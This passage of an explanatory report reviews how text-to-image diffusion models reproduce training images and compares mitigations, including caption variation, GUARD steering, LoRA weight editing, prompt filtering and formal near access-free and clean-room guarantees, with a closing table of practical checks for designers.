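Near-copies became much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed most duplicates from the training data, but template copies survived. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* reports a test in which Stable Diffusion 2.1 was given 100,000 randomly chosen user-written prompts and its outputs were compared with about 400 million training images. About 1,200 outputs, or 1.2%, had an SSCD score above 0.5. Some of these were false alarms, but the search covered only about 40% of the training set, so it probably missed some copies too. Even with most duplicates removed, about one output in a hundred may have repeated part of a training image.

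Developers can also vary the captions, so that no single caption is tied to one picture. The same researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 pictures, first with one caption each and then with 20 extra machine-written captions per picture to choose from at random. The similarity score that 95% of outputs fall below dropped from 0.64 to 0.42, with little effect on image quality. Adding random words to the user's prompt also reduced the score, but only to 0.52.

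*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* describes a method that adds the objects in a picture and their positions to its caption, such as "with a chair in the top left". The method had a copy rate of 2.6%, compared with 7.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it matched prompts less well, scoring 23.1 compared with 27.8. A model from the earlier research on copying had a slightly higher copy rate, 3.2%, but matched prompts much better, scoring 30.5.

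These methods address near-copies and partial copies. They do little about characters, since pictures of Mario with more varied captions still all show Mario.

### Steering generation away from a memorised image

Most text-to-image diffusion models estimate the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. The program then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. If the model has memorised a picture for that prompt, the exaggeration pulls the output towards it.

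GUARD, the method in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, changes this calculation. At each step, the program:

1. estimates the noise without the prompt (n₀);
2. estimates it with the prompt (n₋) and records how heavily the picture draws on each word or marker in the prompt;
3. flags any word or marker that has far more influence than the others;
4. estimates the noise again with the flagged items turned down (n₊);
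5. moves towards the third estimate and away from the second.

The last step uses this formula, where s and r set the strength of the two movements:

noise = n₀ + s(n₊ − n₀) − r(n₋ − n₀)

Suppose the three estimates for one value in the picture are 0.2 without the prompt, 0.6 with it and 0.3 with the flagged words turned down. With s = 7.5, ordinary generation gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2. GUARD with r = 1 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.55, so the memorised prompt has much less effect.

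The researchers tested GUARD on prompts that reliably reproduce training images:

| Model and type of copy | SSCD similarity to the training image | Match to the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, near-copies | 0.88 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, template copies | 0.78 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, template copies | 0.74 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.18 |

GUARD almost eliminated the near-copies. The template copies in version 1.4 still had an average similarity above 0.5, perhaps because no single marker triggers them. The match to the prompt fell by 15% to 23%, but this overstates the loss for near-copies, because a memorised picture fits its own caption unusually well. Ordinary pictures from version 1.4 score about 0.30 for prompt match.

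A developer doesn't need to know in advance which prompts are risky, because turning down the flagged words made no significant difference to the pictures from 200 ordinary prompts. However, this test did not include the push away from the second estimate.

Kim and No propose a simpler fix for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which changes the repeated end markers and adds almost no time. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, spread influence across neighbouring words and then strengthen the words of the prompt, so that the model has more information to use when it draws an alternative. Their pictures were as similar to the training images as those from a rival method (0.23 for both), but matched the prompt slightly better (0.273 against 0.265). For one prompt about a performance, the training image showed a guitar, while their version showed the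 performer with a microphone.

Steering leaves the memorised picture in the weights. Midjourney could apply it to every request, but anyone who downloads a model can switch it off. Steering also wouldn't help a developer if a court decided that the model itself was an infringing copy.

### Editing the weights

Yu and colleagues developed a way to edit LoRA add-ons without using the pictures they were trained on. The method splits an add-on's changes into components and compares each with the main patterns in the original model's weights. It keeps the components that fit those patterns, which seem to carry general features, and weakens the others, which seem to carry memorised pictures.

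For an add-on trained on celebrity faces, this reduced average similarity to the memorised pictures from 0.93 to 0.52 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, about as much as removing duplicates before training. It worked less well on the larger SDXL, reducing similarity from 0.84 to 0.68, while removing duplicates reduced it to 0.56. Images matched the prompt slightly better on both models. But Yu and colleagues had repeated 50 pictures 50 times each to force the add-ons to memorise them, so the results may not apply to typical add-ons.

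They also tried 20 add-ons from the sharing site Civitai, covering characters, celebrities and styles. Ten people compared the results with those of four other methods and rated this method best at suppressing the copyrighted character in all 20 cases. The edited add-on for Goku, the hero of *Dragon Ball*, produced a visibly different character. This suggests that editing weights can work on characters, although people who download a Goku add-on want images of Goku.

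Other methods retrain a model to forget a named character or style. The developer needs a list of everything to remove, which is impractical for a training set with billions of pictures. *You Don't Need All That Attention* also cites research in which supposedly forgotten information came back.

### Filtering prompts and outputs

Some services refuse certain names. Midjourney, for example, blocked requests for the work of the photographer Steve McCurry. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 also rewrote prompts to make them more generic. Luxi He and colleagues imitated this rewriting and found that it often fails, partly because the new prompt can still describe the character. The rewriting turned "Mario" into a description of his moustache, cap and overalls, which is still likely to produce an image of Mario.

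They then added negative prompts, which list things for the model to avoid. The numbers below are for Playground v2.5, with 50 characters requested by name:

| Protection | Characters that still appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Rewritten prompt | 14 |
| Negative prompt with the name and ten keywords | 21 |
| Both | 4 |

The combination worked even better on SDXL, where the number fell from 33 to about two, the best reported result for characters in a general model. The pictures kept general traits such as "cartoon mouse", so someone who wanted any cartoon mouse would probably be satisfied.

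Preventing close reproduction depends on knowing which character to avoid. The negative prompt "copyrighted character" had no effect by itself, and He and colleagues assumed that the service had some way to identify the character behind each prompt. A service can do this for Mario, but not for a small manufacturer's chair that nobody there has heard of. The researchers didn't test logos or products.

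Developers can also compare each output with the training set. One method does this during generation and changes the picture if it gets too close to a training image. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, it reduced the similarity of the celebrity faces from 0.93 to 0.40, and the pictures matched their prompts as well as before. It needs the training pictures and a search for every output, so it suits a company that runs its own model. Like any search for matching pictures, it misses characters in new poses.

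### Training only on licensed images

Licensing the training images does not make a model copy them less closely. A licensed photo library can contain the same carpet advertisement a hundred times, and a model trained on it could reproduce the room shown in the advertisement, as Stable Diffusion did. The photographer's licence may cover that copy, but it does not necessarily cover the design of a chair or character in the photograph.

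Training only on licensed images need not lower quality much, as the Cornell model shows. But a model trained this way can still learn a living artist's style from other people's imitations. To keep a particular design out of the training data, the developer would have to check what every picture shows as well as who took it.

### Designs that many pictures share

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) estimates how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a person's face or an artist's style. The estimates for the three models tested ranged from 200 to 600 images, depending on the model and the subject.

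If 10,000 training pictures show Mario and the threshold for characters is similar, a developer would have to remove at least 9,400 of them, and perhaps more than 9,800. This is an example of the Snoopy problem, where methods for detecting a single memorised image don't work because the model learned the character from many images.

Less famous artists benefit more from the threshold, because a general model that has seen only 50 pictures by an illustrator probably can't imitate her on request. But a user can still fine-tune the model on her work, as Kalu did with 32 of Mengert's illustrations.

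### Formal guarantees

Tests can miss copies, so some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the real model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular work. The real model is near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work in the training set:

probability of an output ≤ 2ᵏ × its probability under the safe model

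Here k is measured in bits, so each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. With k = 10, the ratio is 1,024. If the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a copy of an illustration, the real model's chance is at most about one in a million.

The limit is useful only when a chance match is very unlikely. If the safe model would produce a particular plain chair once in a thousand attempts, the formula gives a maximum probability of 1,024 ÷ 1,000, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

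To build such a model, a developer can split the training set in two, keeping everything that shows a given work in the same half. The developer trains one model on each half, gives every output the lower of its two probabilities, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An illustration that only one model has memorised is then a very unlikely output. But if photographs of the Ant chair end up in both halves, both models can learn it and the method doesn't help.

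Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying, in two ways:

- The value of k can vary with the prompt in the method just described. Cohen constructs a model that returns a training work exactly when the prompt describes only its unprotected ideas.
- Even a fixed k limits each prompt separately. A user can recover a work a few bits at a time, so at 10 bits per prompt, a compressed picture of 16,384 bytes would take about 13,000 prompts.

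Cohen built these examples to make the definition fail and accepts that near access-freeness may still help in practice. But the examples show that near access-freeness doesn't guarantee protection against copying.

His alternative borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers receive a description of what a product does but never see the product. It compares the real model with a hypothetical one whose training set contains neither a particular work nor anything derived from it. A user is blameless if their chance of copying the work with the hypothetical model is at most β. A training method is clean if every blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most κ, however many prompts they use.

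Cohen proves that a developer can achieve this with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training item can affect the model. Leaving out a small extra term, the guarantee is:

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the training set gives access to, and a lower ε means stricter privacy. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and β = one in a billion, κ is about 3%. With β = one in a million, κ is more than 1 and the guarantee is empty. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β somewhere between these two values. His own worked examples look more favourable, apparently because they leave out e^ε, which is about 148.

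The training set must also be "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from each copyrighted work. If copyright covers the Ant, the set could include one photograph of it, and no other picture could show the chair, even in the background. Cohen thinks a golden set of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and one large enough to train a general model is "hopeless". A company could fine-tune a general model on a small golden set, but that wouldn't protect users if the general model had already learned the Ant.

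### What a designer can check

A studio can reduce its risk before it uses a generated image, but every precaution misses something:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt several times | A design that keeps coming back, which may be memorised | Occasional copies; it also flags generic designs |
| Reverse image search | Near-copies, partial copies and well-known products | Pictures that aren't online, and designs seen from a new angle |
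| Design registers | Registered shapes, including ones the model never saw | Unregistered designs, works protected only by copyright, and unpublished applications |
| Provider's indemnity | Nothing, but it may pay the costs of a claim | Uses that the terms exclude |

Reverse image search can work well for products, as it did for the backpack that Stable Diffusion had memorised. Searching a design register takes more skill, because the designer has to choose the right product category and judge overall impression from drawings. Even a perfect search would miss some designs, because an EU applicant can keep a registered design unpublished for up to 30 months, and US design patent applications stay secret until the patent is granted.

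According to Cohen, OpenAI's indemnity terms in June 2025 excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products or services. A furniture designer who redraws a generated chair in another company's software and changes the legs has both modified the output and combined it with another company's product. Even when an indemnity applies, it only pays money, and a court could still stop sales of the chair.

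Cohen suggests that the provider should pay whenever the copied work appears too often in its training data, whatever the customer did with the output. Experts could check how often the work appears by examining the training set. This would suit designers better, because the provider would bear the cost, and only the provider can count how many pictures of the Ant the model was trained on.
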